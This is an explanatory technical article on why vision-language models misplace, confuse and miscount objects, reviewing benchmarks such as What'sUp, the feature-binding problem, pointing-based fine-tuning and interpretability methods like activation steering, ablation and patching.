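# Why vision-language models misplace, mix up and miscount objects, and how activation steering tests the explanations

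## How a vision-language model handles several objects, and what it gets wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Most current VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, with a language model, which processes those vectors alongside the words of a question. VLMs describe photographs, operate computer screens and have recently begun to control robots, yet they make surprising mistakes when an image contains several objects. They swap left and right, give one object's colour to its neighbour, report objects that are absent, and miscount.

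Researchers have proposed several internal causes for these mistakes, which they test by intervening in the model while it runs. In activation steering, for instance, they change the model's internal vectors along a chosen direction and observe whether the answer changes. To understand these experiments, readers need some idea of what the vectors are and how often models still make the mistakes.

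### From image to answer

A vision-language model might be shown an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and asked, "Is the square left of the circle?" *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses similar scenes of coloured shapes on a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels.

The vision encoder first cuts the image into patches. At a common patch size of 14 by 14 pixels, this canvas yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches, most of them blank. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. The vectors then pass through layers of attention, an operation in which each vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. By the end, the vector for a patch in the middle of the square can hold information about the patch's own red color, the edges around it, and even the circle.

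A small network called the projector then converts each encoder vector to the length the language model uses. Its outputs, called visual tokens, represent patches of the image inside the language model. The model receives them in a sequence, as it does words, usually before the question.

Inside the language model every token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

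h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

The update combines information that attention brings in from other tokens with the output of a separate small network applied to the token itself. A layer can only add to the token's representation, but it can cancel something already there by adding its negative.

In these language models, attention lets a token take in information only from earlier tokens, so visual tokens that precede the question cannot depend on it. They have the same values at every layer whether the user asks if the square is left of the circle or if the circle is left of the square. The model can therefore process the difference between the two questions only at the text tokens. The vectors at the object-word tokens, "square" and "circle", can use information from the patches where those shapes lie, and the last token of the prompt can use information from both words and the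 image.

At that last token the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The answer then comes down to one difference:

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

If m is positive, the model answers "yes". Many experiments measure shifts in a difference like this one, because it can shift a lot before the answer changes.

Song and colleagues found support for this order of events in three open-weight VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They copied internal vectors from a run on one scene into a run on the same scene with its two objects swapped. This changed the answer when they copied the vectors at the visual tokens in early to middle layers, at the object words in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. An error could therefore arise at different points. The encoder may represent the layout imprecisely, an object word may pick up information from the wrong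 patches, or the vector at the object word may contain the correct location without that information ever affecting the logits.

### Directions, overlap and probes

A vector in the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 entries, and usually no single entry stands for "red". Researchers look for a direction instead. One recipe is to average the activations over many images that contain something red and subtract the average over images that do not:

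v(red) = mean of h over red images − mean of h over other images

The result is a concept vector. If the model represents "red" as a direction, the projection of an activation onto v(red) measures how strongly the activation encodes red, and adding a multiple of v(red) should push the model's answers towards red. Some concepts do not behave this way, so each one has to be tested.

Cosine similarity measures how far two concept vectors point the same way:

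cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors, called their "overlap" from here on, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a direction of length 1 for each color and shape, all perpendicular to each other, and builds its vector for "red square" by adding the red and square directions. The vectors for "red square" and "red circle" then have a dot product of 1, because they share the red direction, and each has length √2, so their overlap is 1/2. "Red square" and "blue circle" share neither color nor shape, so their overlap is 0. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) attributes multi-object errors to interference between overlapping vectors.

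A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes w · h + b from the activation vector h and outputs "left" if the result is positive and "right" otherwise. The experimenter fits w and b on some scenes and tests them on others. Song and colleagues also repeated their location predictions with shuffled labels, which is a useful check because a classifier with thousands of inputs can find patterns in noise. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not whether the model uses it.

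### Five kinds of error

With the red square and the blue circle in view, a model can go wrong in at least these ways:

- Wrong relation: it places the square to the right of the circle.
- Wrong feature: it reports a blue square. When the stray feature belongs to another object in the image, psychologists call the report an illusory conjunction. It is the classic symptom of the binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which features go together.
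- Absent object reported: it answers "yes" when asked whether there is a green triangle. The usual word for this is hallucination.
- Present object missed: it describes the square and leaves out the circle.
- Wrong count: it reports three shapes.

A wrong answer can fit more than one type of error. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a red circle?" when there is none, it has reported an absent object, but it may also have swapped the colours of two objects. A wrong count of one may result from a missed object. Benchmarks that record only right or wrong answers often cannot separate these cases. The distinction matters because the proposed causes differ. Overlapping vectors for "red" and "orange" might explain a wrong colour but would do little to explain a reversed left and right.

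### What'sUp and the training-data explanation

Relations between objects have the longest record of careful testing. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) designed a test to isolate relations, which older question sets had mixed with recognising objects and attributes. They photographed pairs of household objects from a tripod, changing as little as possible between shots except the objects' positions. The resulting collection, What'sUp, has 205 sets of four photographs. In half of the collection, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the other half, an object is left of, right of, in front of or behind a second object on a black tabletop. Each photograph comes with four captions that differ only in the preposition, and the model has to score the right one highest. A model that always prefers "mug on table" because mugs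 are usually on tables gets only one of the four photographs in a set right.

Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models on these photographs and on two companion sets that they drew from existing image collections. All 18 did badly, and many scored within a few points of chance. The often quoted figure of 56% is the average across the three sets for a version of the model BLIP fine-tuned on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. That version came near human accuracy on VQAv2. Chance for the three-set average is 41.7%, and the human estimate is 98.8%. On What'sUp alone, the same model scored 47.8%, compared with 25% for chance and 100% for people.

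Most of the 18 models were CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption fits an image but don't generate answers, so they aren't VLMs in the present sense. They matter here because many later VLMs adopted a CLIP-style encoder.

The photographs also allowed a direct test of whether relations are directions in CLIP's image vectors. The test takes the vector for a mug on a table, subtracts the vector for the mug under the table, and adds the vector for a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" work as directions, the result should lie nearest to the vector for the bowl on the table. It did so in 9% of cases, on average over four CLIP models. With four candidates to choose from, 9% is below chance, probably because the sum contains the vector for the bowl under the table and seldom moves far from it. When Kamath and colleagues edited the objects' colours and ran the same arithmetic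 on "red" and "yellow", it worked in 61% of cases, so the method was much more successful for colour, at least for a single object, than for position.

The training data and objective may explain why these models handle position poorly. Kamath and colleagues found spatial prepositions in only about 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of image–caption pairs from the web that developers used to train some of these models. Even those prepositions were often unreliable, since "left" might mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture, and a caption such as "a house above water" can be guessed without the image. The training objective also did little to teach position. CLIP learns by matching each image to its own caption within a large batch, and a batch almost never contains two captions that differ only in "left" and "right", so a model can do well while ignoring the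 difference.

Training on more of the right data mostly did not help, which suggests that scarcity is not the whole problem. Further training a CLIP model on 4 million LAION pairs with prepositions raised its What'sUp score from 31.0% to 33.1%. Adding captions with the preposition reversed, to force the model to learn the distinction, left it unable to fit its training data, and its score fell to 29.3%. Training on spatial captions derived from the two companion collections raised scores on those collections by about 15 points but lowered the What'sUp score by 4. Replacing "behind" in captions with "in the background", a phrase common in LAION, did help, raising accuracy on a two-way choice from 52% to 67%.

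That last result fits the training-data explanation. The failure with reversed captions fits it less well, because the model was given the contrast that the explanation says was missing and still could not learn it. Kamath and colleagues suspected that CLIP needs supervision at the level of image regions, or a different architecture. The training-data explanation addresses why a model might never learn relations, but it does little to locate the fault inside a model that has partly learned them.

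### How often models err in 2026

In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the photographs from the original test, and both GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B got more than 99% right. They also annotated frames from indoor scans, with one set of questions about where a single object is in the image and another about where two objects are relative to each other.

| Model | What'sUp | Indoor frames, one object | Indoor frames, two objects |
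|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-ITM (2023) | 37.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 64.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.5 | 74.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.7 | 80.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4 | 85.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Deng and colleagues.*

Wrong relations between two plainly visible objects have therefore become much rarer, and this is the only type of error that allows a clear comparison between older and newer models. However, the photographs have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. The indoor frames are harder. On these, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 14 points lower when a question involves a second object. GPT-5 scores no lower, so its remaining errors do not seem to come from difficulty with several objects. The comparison is loose because the two-object questions include "in front of" and "behind".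 There is also no human score for these frames, so some of the errors may come from ambiguous questions.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 88% on What'sUp for Qwen3-VL-8B, well below what Deng and colleagues found for a smaller model in the same family, and the most likely reason is the prompt or answer format. In the same paper, four of the five open models score at least 96% on simple synthetic scenes and 62% to 88% on the What'sUp photographs. Simple scenes, such as a red square and a blue circle, are therefore easy for many current models, so experiments that use them often examine a model that is answering correctly.

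There is little evidence on the strongest closed models. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), a dataset of scanned rooms with a small spatial test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% on relative position and 27.4% on distance, where a numeric answer had to fall within 10% of the true value or within 10 centimetres. The test has 500 questions spread over six types, so 92.8% is roughly six mistakes in 83 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much older open model, made about eight. A gap of two questions is too small to rank the models, but both results put the error rate on ordinary left–right and above–below questions below one in ten.

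The errors return when scenes are cluttered. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs with 21 objects on average, many of them partly hidden. The best model overall, InternVL3.5-72B, answered 54.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 87.6% for people. GPT-5-mini scored 62.7% on the relative-position questions. The closed models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests a harder skill, making predictions about spatial arrangements. The best general-purpose open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 39.3%, nearly 19 points below the best closed model and 48 below people.

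Whether a model reasons before it answers can affect its results more than the choice of model. SpatialTunnel, a yes-or-no test from *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), separates scenes that follow the usual perspective cues from scenes that contradict them. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% on it without reasoning and 95.3% with reasoning. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

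The remaining errors in spatial relations tend to favor one direction over its opposite. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), where models must point at the right item on a computer screen, 15 of 19 models did better on "left of" than on "right of", and every closed model showed this bias. The average gap across all 19 was 17 points. The paper suggests this is because Western interfaces put their main controls on the left. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) swapped the two objects in the question, which should reverse the answer. In the study's core Qwen and InternVL models, 64% to 93% of the wrong left–right and up–down answers stayed the same after the swap. This is partly because the models prefer one word, which they also do when shown a blank image. About half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct left–right answers also stayed the same, compared with 66% of its errors, so some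 of its correct answers are evidently lucky.

Song and colleagues accounted for that kind of luck by counting a pair of questions as correct only if the model answered both correctly. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 88.9% of single What'sUp questions correctly, but only 78.3% of pairs in which the two objects had swapped places in the photograph.

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on false reports. It tested models with long yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. GPT-5.4 answered 72.2% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 79.9% correctly. Both did much worse when the correct answer was "no". GPT-5.4 fell from 79.7% on "yes" questions to 59.3% on "no" questions, and Claude fell from 87.6% to 66.6%. The open model GLM-4.1-9B did not show this drop. A mistaken "yes" can mean that the model reported an absent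 object or a relation that does not hold, and the score does not separate the two. Some of the gap may also come from the labels. The questions come from GQA, one of the collections used by Kamath and colleagues, who removed by hand images where several objects of the same kind stood in different relations. In such an image, "yes" can be a fair answer to a question labelled "no".

None of these benchmarks gives a separate rate for missed objects or for colours attached to the wrong object, so the steep decline on What'sUp cannot be used to estimate either rate.

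## Objects that share features and the binding problem

A list of features leaves out which features go together. If a model records an image only as "red, blue, square, circle", a red square next to a blue circle gives the same record as a blue square next to a red circle. Adding up concept vectors doesn't help, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle) = v(blue) + v(square) + v(red) + v(circle)

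Anything the model computes from this sum alone will be the same for both images, so it has to solve the binding problem to tell them apart.

A visual token from the middle of the red square can hold "red" and "square" together, so a VLM does not start from such a list. The binding problem can arise when attention mixes many patches into one token. Suppose a model has to find a red square among 50 objects. Each object's vector h is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Attention weights are proportional to exp(q · h), with q = v(red) + v(square), so the red square scores 2 and a red circle or a blue square scores 1. If the other 49 objects are 24 red circles and 25 blue squares, the red square gets about 5% of the attention. The mixture then contains red at a strength of 0.52 and square at 0.54. If another red circle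 replaces the red square, both strengths are 0.50.

In a search for a green circle among 49 red ones, with q = v(green), the target again gets about 5% of the attention, but the mixture now contains green at a strength of 0.05 when the target is present and zero when it is absent. Adding red circles can't produce any green, whereas in the first search, a few more red circles and a few fewer blue squares would change the strengths by more than the target does. Shared features could therefore cause errors that crowding alone would not, although real models have many attention heads and layers and can do better than this.

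### How people search for combinations of features

Psychologists studied the binding problem long before VLMs existed. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation automatically, across the whole visual field at once, but need focused attention to combine them. Attention moves from one location to the next, and the features at each location are combined into one object. Without attention, features from different objects can combine at random into illusory conjunctions. Expectations limit these errors, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. In an earlier experiment by Treisman, people often judged two displays to be the same when two items had exchanged colours.

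On this theory, finding a combination of features should take longer with every added object, but finding a single feature should not. Treisman and Gelade gave six participants cards with up to 30 coloured letters. In one condition, the participants looked for a green T among brown T's and green X's. In the other, they looked for a blue letter or an S among the same letters. The time to find the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that implied about 60 milliseconds for each letter scanned. When a card contained a blue letter or an S, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds.

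People also took roughly twice as long per letter to decide that there was no green T as to find one, as expected if they checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, on average about halfway through. The results were less clear on cards without a blue letter or an S, where search times did rise with the number of letters, though less steeply.

Researchers have since softened the strict division between the two kinds of search. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) summarises the Guided Search account, in which features such as colour steer attention towards likely targets, so someone looking for a red T can skip the black letters. People also see sharply only at the centre of their gaze and have to move their eyes around a crowded display, which *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) lists among the limits on human search. These eye movements may account for some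 of the search time that each letter adds. VLMs don't make them, so if a model also gets worse as a display fills up, the cause need not be the same.

### The first systematic tests on vision-language models

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic case that the binding problem explains VLM errors. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on search, counting, scene description and visual analogy. They also tested text-to-image models on versions of the counting and description tasks.

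In the easier search task, the models looked for a green circle among red circles. In the harder one, they looked for a green L among red L's and green T's. The images had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half contained the target. Every model was perfect on the easier task at every number of distractors. On the harder task, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. The same happened in rendered 3D scenes with spheres and cubes.

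This resembles the human result, but the experiment was less well controlled than the original. Treisman and Gelade used the same distractors in both conditions, to rule out the possibility that the hard search was harder only because its display was more varied. Campbell and colleagues used one kind of distractor in the easy search and two in the hard one. Their easy search also required only colour, so some of the decline could come from difficulty in telling an L from a T in a crowded display. The models also failed even though the prompt asked them to describe each shape before they concluded, which gave them the chance to go through the objects in order.

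To test counting, Campbell and colleagues showed the models 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since identical objects compete for the same features. But swapping the colours of two identical objects changes nothing, so illusory conjunctions can't explain the low scores for identical objects. Interference can explain them only if binding also includes keeping track of which object is where.

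The description task is the closest to a direct test. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. To measure how much the objects shared features, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. If the model assigns the yellow triangle's colour to the X, it reports a yellow X that isn't there.

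When no two objects are identical, the number of triplets works out as

T = Σ (n_colour − 1)(n_shape − 1)

where the sum runs over all objects, n_colour is the number of objects with the same colour as the current one, including itself, and n_shape is the number with the same shape. In the example, only the green triangle shares its colour with one object and its shape with another, so T = 1.

The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, in both flat and 3D images, and also in scenes with more objects. This is good evidence that shared features make description harder, but weaker evidence that the errors are illusory conjunctions. The error measure was an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, which counts omitted objects as well as wrongly described ones. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and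 colleagues, 2025), which reused the task, reports that models miss objects more often than they invent them. The triplet count is also an imperfect measure of risk. A scene with all four combinations of two colours and two shapes has four triplets, yet exchanging features could not produce an object that isn't already there. A better test would check how often the false objects in a model's list are the ones the triplets predict. Later work instead scores search scenes by how much the model's own concept vectors overlap.

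In the analogy task, the models had to find the pair of objects with the same relations as a source pair, for example "same shape, different colour". Campbell and colleagues presented the pairs either together in one image or as separate images. Separating them raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91% to 99% on the analogies, and from 85% to 100% on naming all the features. Separate images may also give the model more visual tokens for each object, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interference between objects. Binding also does not account for every failure, since Gemini named all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% and 60% of the analogies.

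Campbell and colleagues also argue that the binding errors suggest VLMs use a compositional code, which reuses the same representation of a feature across objects. Ten colours and ten shapes then need only 20 representations, and whatever the model learns about red squares can carry over to other red things. A conjunctive code would have a separate representation for every combination of features. It would need 100 representations for the same colours and shapes, but it would have no binding problem, because "red square" and "red circle" would not interfere. Campbell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on scenes with several objects might remove the errors by making the code less compositional, and that the model would then generalise less well.

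### Newer models, and what kind of mistake they make

Newer models have since replaced all four. Wick tested older and newer models on a similar search, for a red T among red L's and black T's. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini 54%, which is about chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90% without reasoning and 98% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached 98%. Each figure comes from 50 displays, so 98% means one mistake.

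Almost all the mistakes were misses. The models hardly ever reported a red T that wasn't there, which is the mistake they should make if they form illusory conjunctions by joining the red of an L to the shape of a black T. The binding account can also explain misses, since a model that can't confirm that "red" and "T" belong to the same letter may answer "no". But in that case the search results are evidence that interference makes models miss objects, which is a different error from giving one object's colour to another.

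Wick also counted the reasoning tokens that models wrote before answering, as a stand-in for human search time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each letter added to the hard search, and almost no more in a search for colour alone. This resembles the human pattern, except that GPT-5.5 wrote more tokens per letter when the target was present, while people spend longer per item when it is absent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a median of about five tokens per display and still got nearly everything right. So at least one strong closed model can find a combination of features among 32 letters without writing out a search, though it is unknown whether it checks the letters one at a time internally.

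### Measuring binding in an image encoder

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the model's vectors lacked the right pairings or a later step failed to use them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a definition that applies to the vectors themselves. They describe a scene with two codes. The feature code F has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code O has one entry for each possible combination of features. For the two scenes at the start of this section, with features in the order red, blue, square, circle and objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle:

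- red square and blue circle: F = (1, 1, 1, 1), O = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- blue square and red circle: F = (1, 1, 1, 1), O = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The binding information in a representation Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about the object code:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about O, in bits, before looking at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. A representation that holds only the feature code leaves the whole bit unresolved, so its binding information is zero, while one that keeps the pairings has 1 bit. In larger collections of scenes the features alone give some clue about the objects. To remove that contribution, Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information:

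I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

They estimate H(O | Z) by training probes to predict the object code from Z. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(O | Z), so a weak probe underestimates the binding information.

Their main experiment ran DINOv2-Large, an image encoder, on images of 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The encoder produces a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty.

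| Vectors and probe | Binding information, bits | Share of the total, % | Share beyond features, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 17.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Summary vector, neural network | 19.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 36.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

*Binding information in DINOv2-Large, from Huang and colleagues.*

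A linear probe on the summary vector detects which features are present but recovers almost nothing about how they pair up. A quadratic probe multiplies entries of the vector with each other, so it can respond to "red" and "square" jointly, and it recovers most of what the much larger neural network does. Tests that rely on linear probes can therefore badly underestimate binding. The summary vector still loses about half of the information, while the patch vectors keep nearly all of it. When an object was in the image, the attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch where that object appeared.

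VLMs usually receive the patch vectors, so the result suggests that the pairings are available at the encoder's output and that the errors arise later. The evidence is incomplete because Huang and colleagues ran the patch-by-patch test only on DINOv2. For CLIP, the more common kind of encoder in VLMs, they measured the summary vector together with an average over the patches. Together, these held 47.7% of the binding information beyond features at a resolution of 224 pixels and 56.4% at 336 pixels, with seven colours and seven shapes. In scenes of 3D objects, DINOv2's share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as a lower camera made the objects cover each other more.

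Once a layer has lost binding information from all its vectors, later layers can't restore it from the image alone. Huang and colleagues caution that a layer can also fail to use binding information that is still present.

### Drawing lines on the image

If interference between objects causes the errors, models should make fewer of them when they process only a few objects at a time. The easiest way to test this is to change the image rather than the model. Izadi and colleagues drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the resulting four rows, and instructed the model to scan row by row. The baseline was the original image with the same task prompt, minus the scanning instruction. In the search task, both prompts already asked the model to describe each shape.

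| Model | Search score | Counting, % correct | Description errors | Relations, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0 → 38.8 | 1.94 → 1.62 | 43.0 → 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 34.2 → 36.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 29.5 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8 → 40.8 | 8.12 → 7.39 | 48.5 → 50.0 |

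*Results on flat synthetic scenes, plain image → image with lines, from Izadi and colleagues. The search score is the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0. Fewer description errors are better.*

The lines helped most with search and counting, and less with description, which depends most directly on pairing colours with shapes. Llama 4 made more description errors with the lines than without, and in 3D scenes GPT-4o's errors stayed about the same, at 7.91 and 7.98. If the lines worked mainly by preventing illusory conjunctions, description should have improved more clearly. They may instead work mainly by keeping the model from skipping objects.

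Some of the gains in counting also look suspicious. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 45%, 59% and 77% of scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but in only 13% and 10% of scenes with 14 and 18. Three lines divide the image into four rows, and 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four. The model may often have assumed that every row held the same number of objects and added up the rows, although its 41% accuracy on scenes with 10 objects doesn't fit this explanation.

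Izadi and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the method mattered. On GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning without changing the image did worse than the lines on all four tasks. When they asked the model to divide a plain image into four rows in its head and list the objects in each, it again did worse than with drawn lines. Words alone are therefore not enough. Variants of the drawing gave a more mixed picture:

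- Without row numbers, the search score hardly changed, at 0.70, but counting accuracy fell from 31.6% to 19.1%, close to the 16.9% for a plain image.
- Vertical columns gave the best search score, 0.76, and did nothing for counting.
- A full grid helped search about as much as rows did, but raised description errors from 1.81 on the plain image to 2.43.

Almost any division of the image helps GPT-4o find a target, but only numbered rows help it count. If serial processing explained both improvements, the way the image is divided should matter less. None of the variants tests the lines without the scanning instruction, so it is also unclear whether the lines help by themselves.

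To see whether Qwen2.5-VL went row by row, Izadi and colleagues looked at its attention while it counted. With the lines, the model attended most to each row while writing that row's count. When it was given the same instruction with a plain image, its attention spread more widely and it miscounted two of the rows. These are individual examples, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

### Models trained to point

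A stricter test is to train a model to go through the objects one at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied pointing, in which the model writes each object's x and y coordinates before moving on to the next.

They first looked for signs of interference in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it single letters in four colours and four shapes, then compared the similarities between its vectors with the patterns expected under the two codes that Campbell and colleagues had distinguished. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern, in which a red L partly resembles a red T, and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma-3 were also closer to the compositional pattern, though Gemma-3 by a smaller margin (0.62 against 0.46). These results support the conclusion Campbell and colleagues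 drew from the errors alone.

Haputhanthri and colleagues next measured attention in search scenes with 50 objects. Qwen2.5-VL attended mostly to distractors that shared a colour or a shape with the target. This doesn't confirm that interference causes the errors, although they conclude that it does. A person looking for a red T also attends to other red letters, and according to Guided Search, this helps make human search efficient. The measurements are also averages over images and don't compare failed searches with successful ones.

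The evidence on pointing itself is stronger. The developers of Molmo-7B, an open model, trained it to point at objects but did not train its attention to follow them. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that as Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention still centred on the corresponding object, most closely in layer 19. They then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, and Molmo continued from the later object, skipping those in between. When they inserted the pattern for an earlier object, Molmo continued with the objects it had not yet pointed to, so it evidently keeps some record of those it has already pointed to. The effect came mainly from a few attention heads in layer 19, which the researchers call search heads.

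To test whether pointing reduces errors, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search scenes of 50 objects. The direct version received only the name of the target, such as "blue H", and immediately answered true or false. The pointing version listed the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn, stopping when it reached the target. No training scene had more than one target. In testing, both versions were almost perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with several, even though more targets should make the search easier.

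Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the direct version had learned a statistical shortcut that worked only on scenes like those in training, which fits the earlier warning about fine-tuning and generalisation. But the direct version could find a single letter among 49 distractors without writing any intermediate steps. Its test targets were colour and shape combinations that had never been targets in training, so it had apparently learned more than a set of memorised pairs. The test with extra targets also gives pointing an advantage, because a search that stops at the first target gets shorter as targets become more common.

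Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the two versions to count up to ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15, and the versions differed in the same way. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, though it had never had to give a number above ten in training.

### What the controls exclude

Pointing might help by giving the model more computation rather than by improving binding. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and a list of coordinates can run to hundreds of tokens. To test this, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained a version that wrote a row of dots before its answer. That version did worse than the pointing version, as did one that answered directly but had a much longer prompt. Extra computation without content is therefore not enough to explain the benefit.

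Extra training is harder to rule out, because the pointing version learns from the place, colour and shape of every object it passes, while the direct version gets one word of feedback per scene. In one further control, the model described each object but wrote dots in place of the coordinates. In another, it gave the same coordinates and descriptions as in pointing, but with the description first. Both did worse than giving the coordinates first. The second control used the same training labels as pointing in a different order, so the amount of feedback can't explain the gap. The result also agrees with Treisman and Gelade's prediction that people must locate a combination of features before they can identify it.

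These controls explain why pointing beats other ways of listing objects, but not how much of its advantage over direct answering comes from richer training. To test this, researchers could train a model on pointing and then make it answer without pointing. If it kept most of the improvement, the training would account for more of the improvement than the step-by-step procedure. Training clearly matters, since the original Qwen2.5-VL counted very badly when given the pointing instructions without the fine-tuning.

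There is some evidence that the procedure matters while the model runs. Haputhanthri and colleagues also located search heads in Qwen2.5-VL and blocked them from attending to the image. Blocking only a few lowered accuracy substantially, whereas blocking random heads or the lowest-scoring heads had little effect, so the model's performance depends on the search heads. The ablation can't show whether ordinary models confuse objects because they use such heads too little. After the pointing training, attention to the target rose and attention to distractors fell, but both changes came together with everything else the model had learned.

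All the fine-tuned models were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuning used synthetic scenes. On real photographs, the pointing version again generalized better to larger counts, but both versions did poorly even with the numbers of objects they had been trained on.

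## How steering, patching and ablation test a proposed cause

Most experiments on a model's internals, including the ablation of Qwen2.5-VL's search heads, show what the model relies on but don't fully explain its mistakes. How much an experiment explains depends on what the researchers changed, by how much, on which images, and what they compared the result with.

### Adding and removing a direction

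Additive steering adds a multiple of a concept vector v to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Directional ablation removes whatever the activation holds along the direction. If v has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let h = (3, 4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. Ablation subtracts 5v = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 2). Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 5.6, 2), whose projection onto v is 7. The third entry stays at 2 in both cases because v has no component there. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, while ablation subtracts v in proportion to each activation's projection onto it.

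A projection of zero can itself be unusual, so mean ablation instead sets the projection to its average over many images. If that average is 4, the result is (2.4, 3.2, 2). This removes what distinguishes the image from others along this direction but leaves the projection at an ordinary value. Researchers ablate whole components in the same way. For example, they replace an attention head's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation).

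Steering also changes the length of the vector, here from 5.4 to 7.3. Scaling the result back to the original length gives about (3.1, 4.1, 1.5), which shrinks the third entry even though adding v left it unchanged. Either way, steering changes more than the concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares several such variants.

### Copying activations between runs

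Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, takes the new value from a real run, as Song and colleagues did with scenes whose objects had swapped places. The model runs on two inputs, x and x′, that differ in one respect, and the researcher copies the activation at one layer and token from the second run into the first:

h(x) ← h(x′)

The first run then continues as usual. If the answer changes to the correct one for x′, the copied activation carries information that affects the answer.

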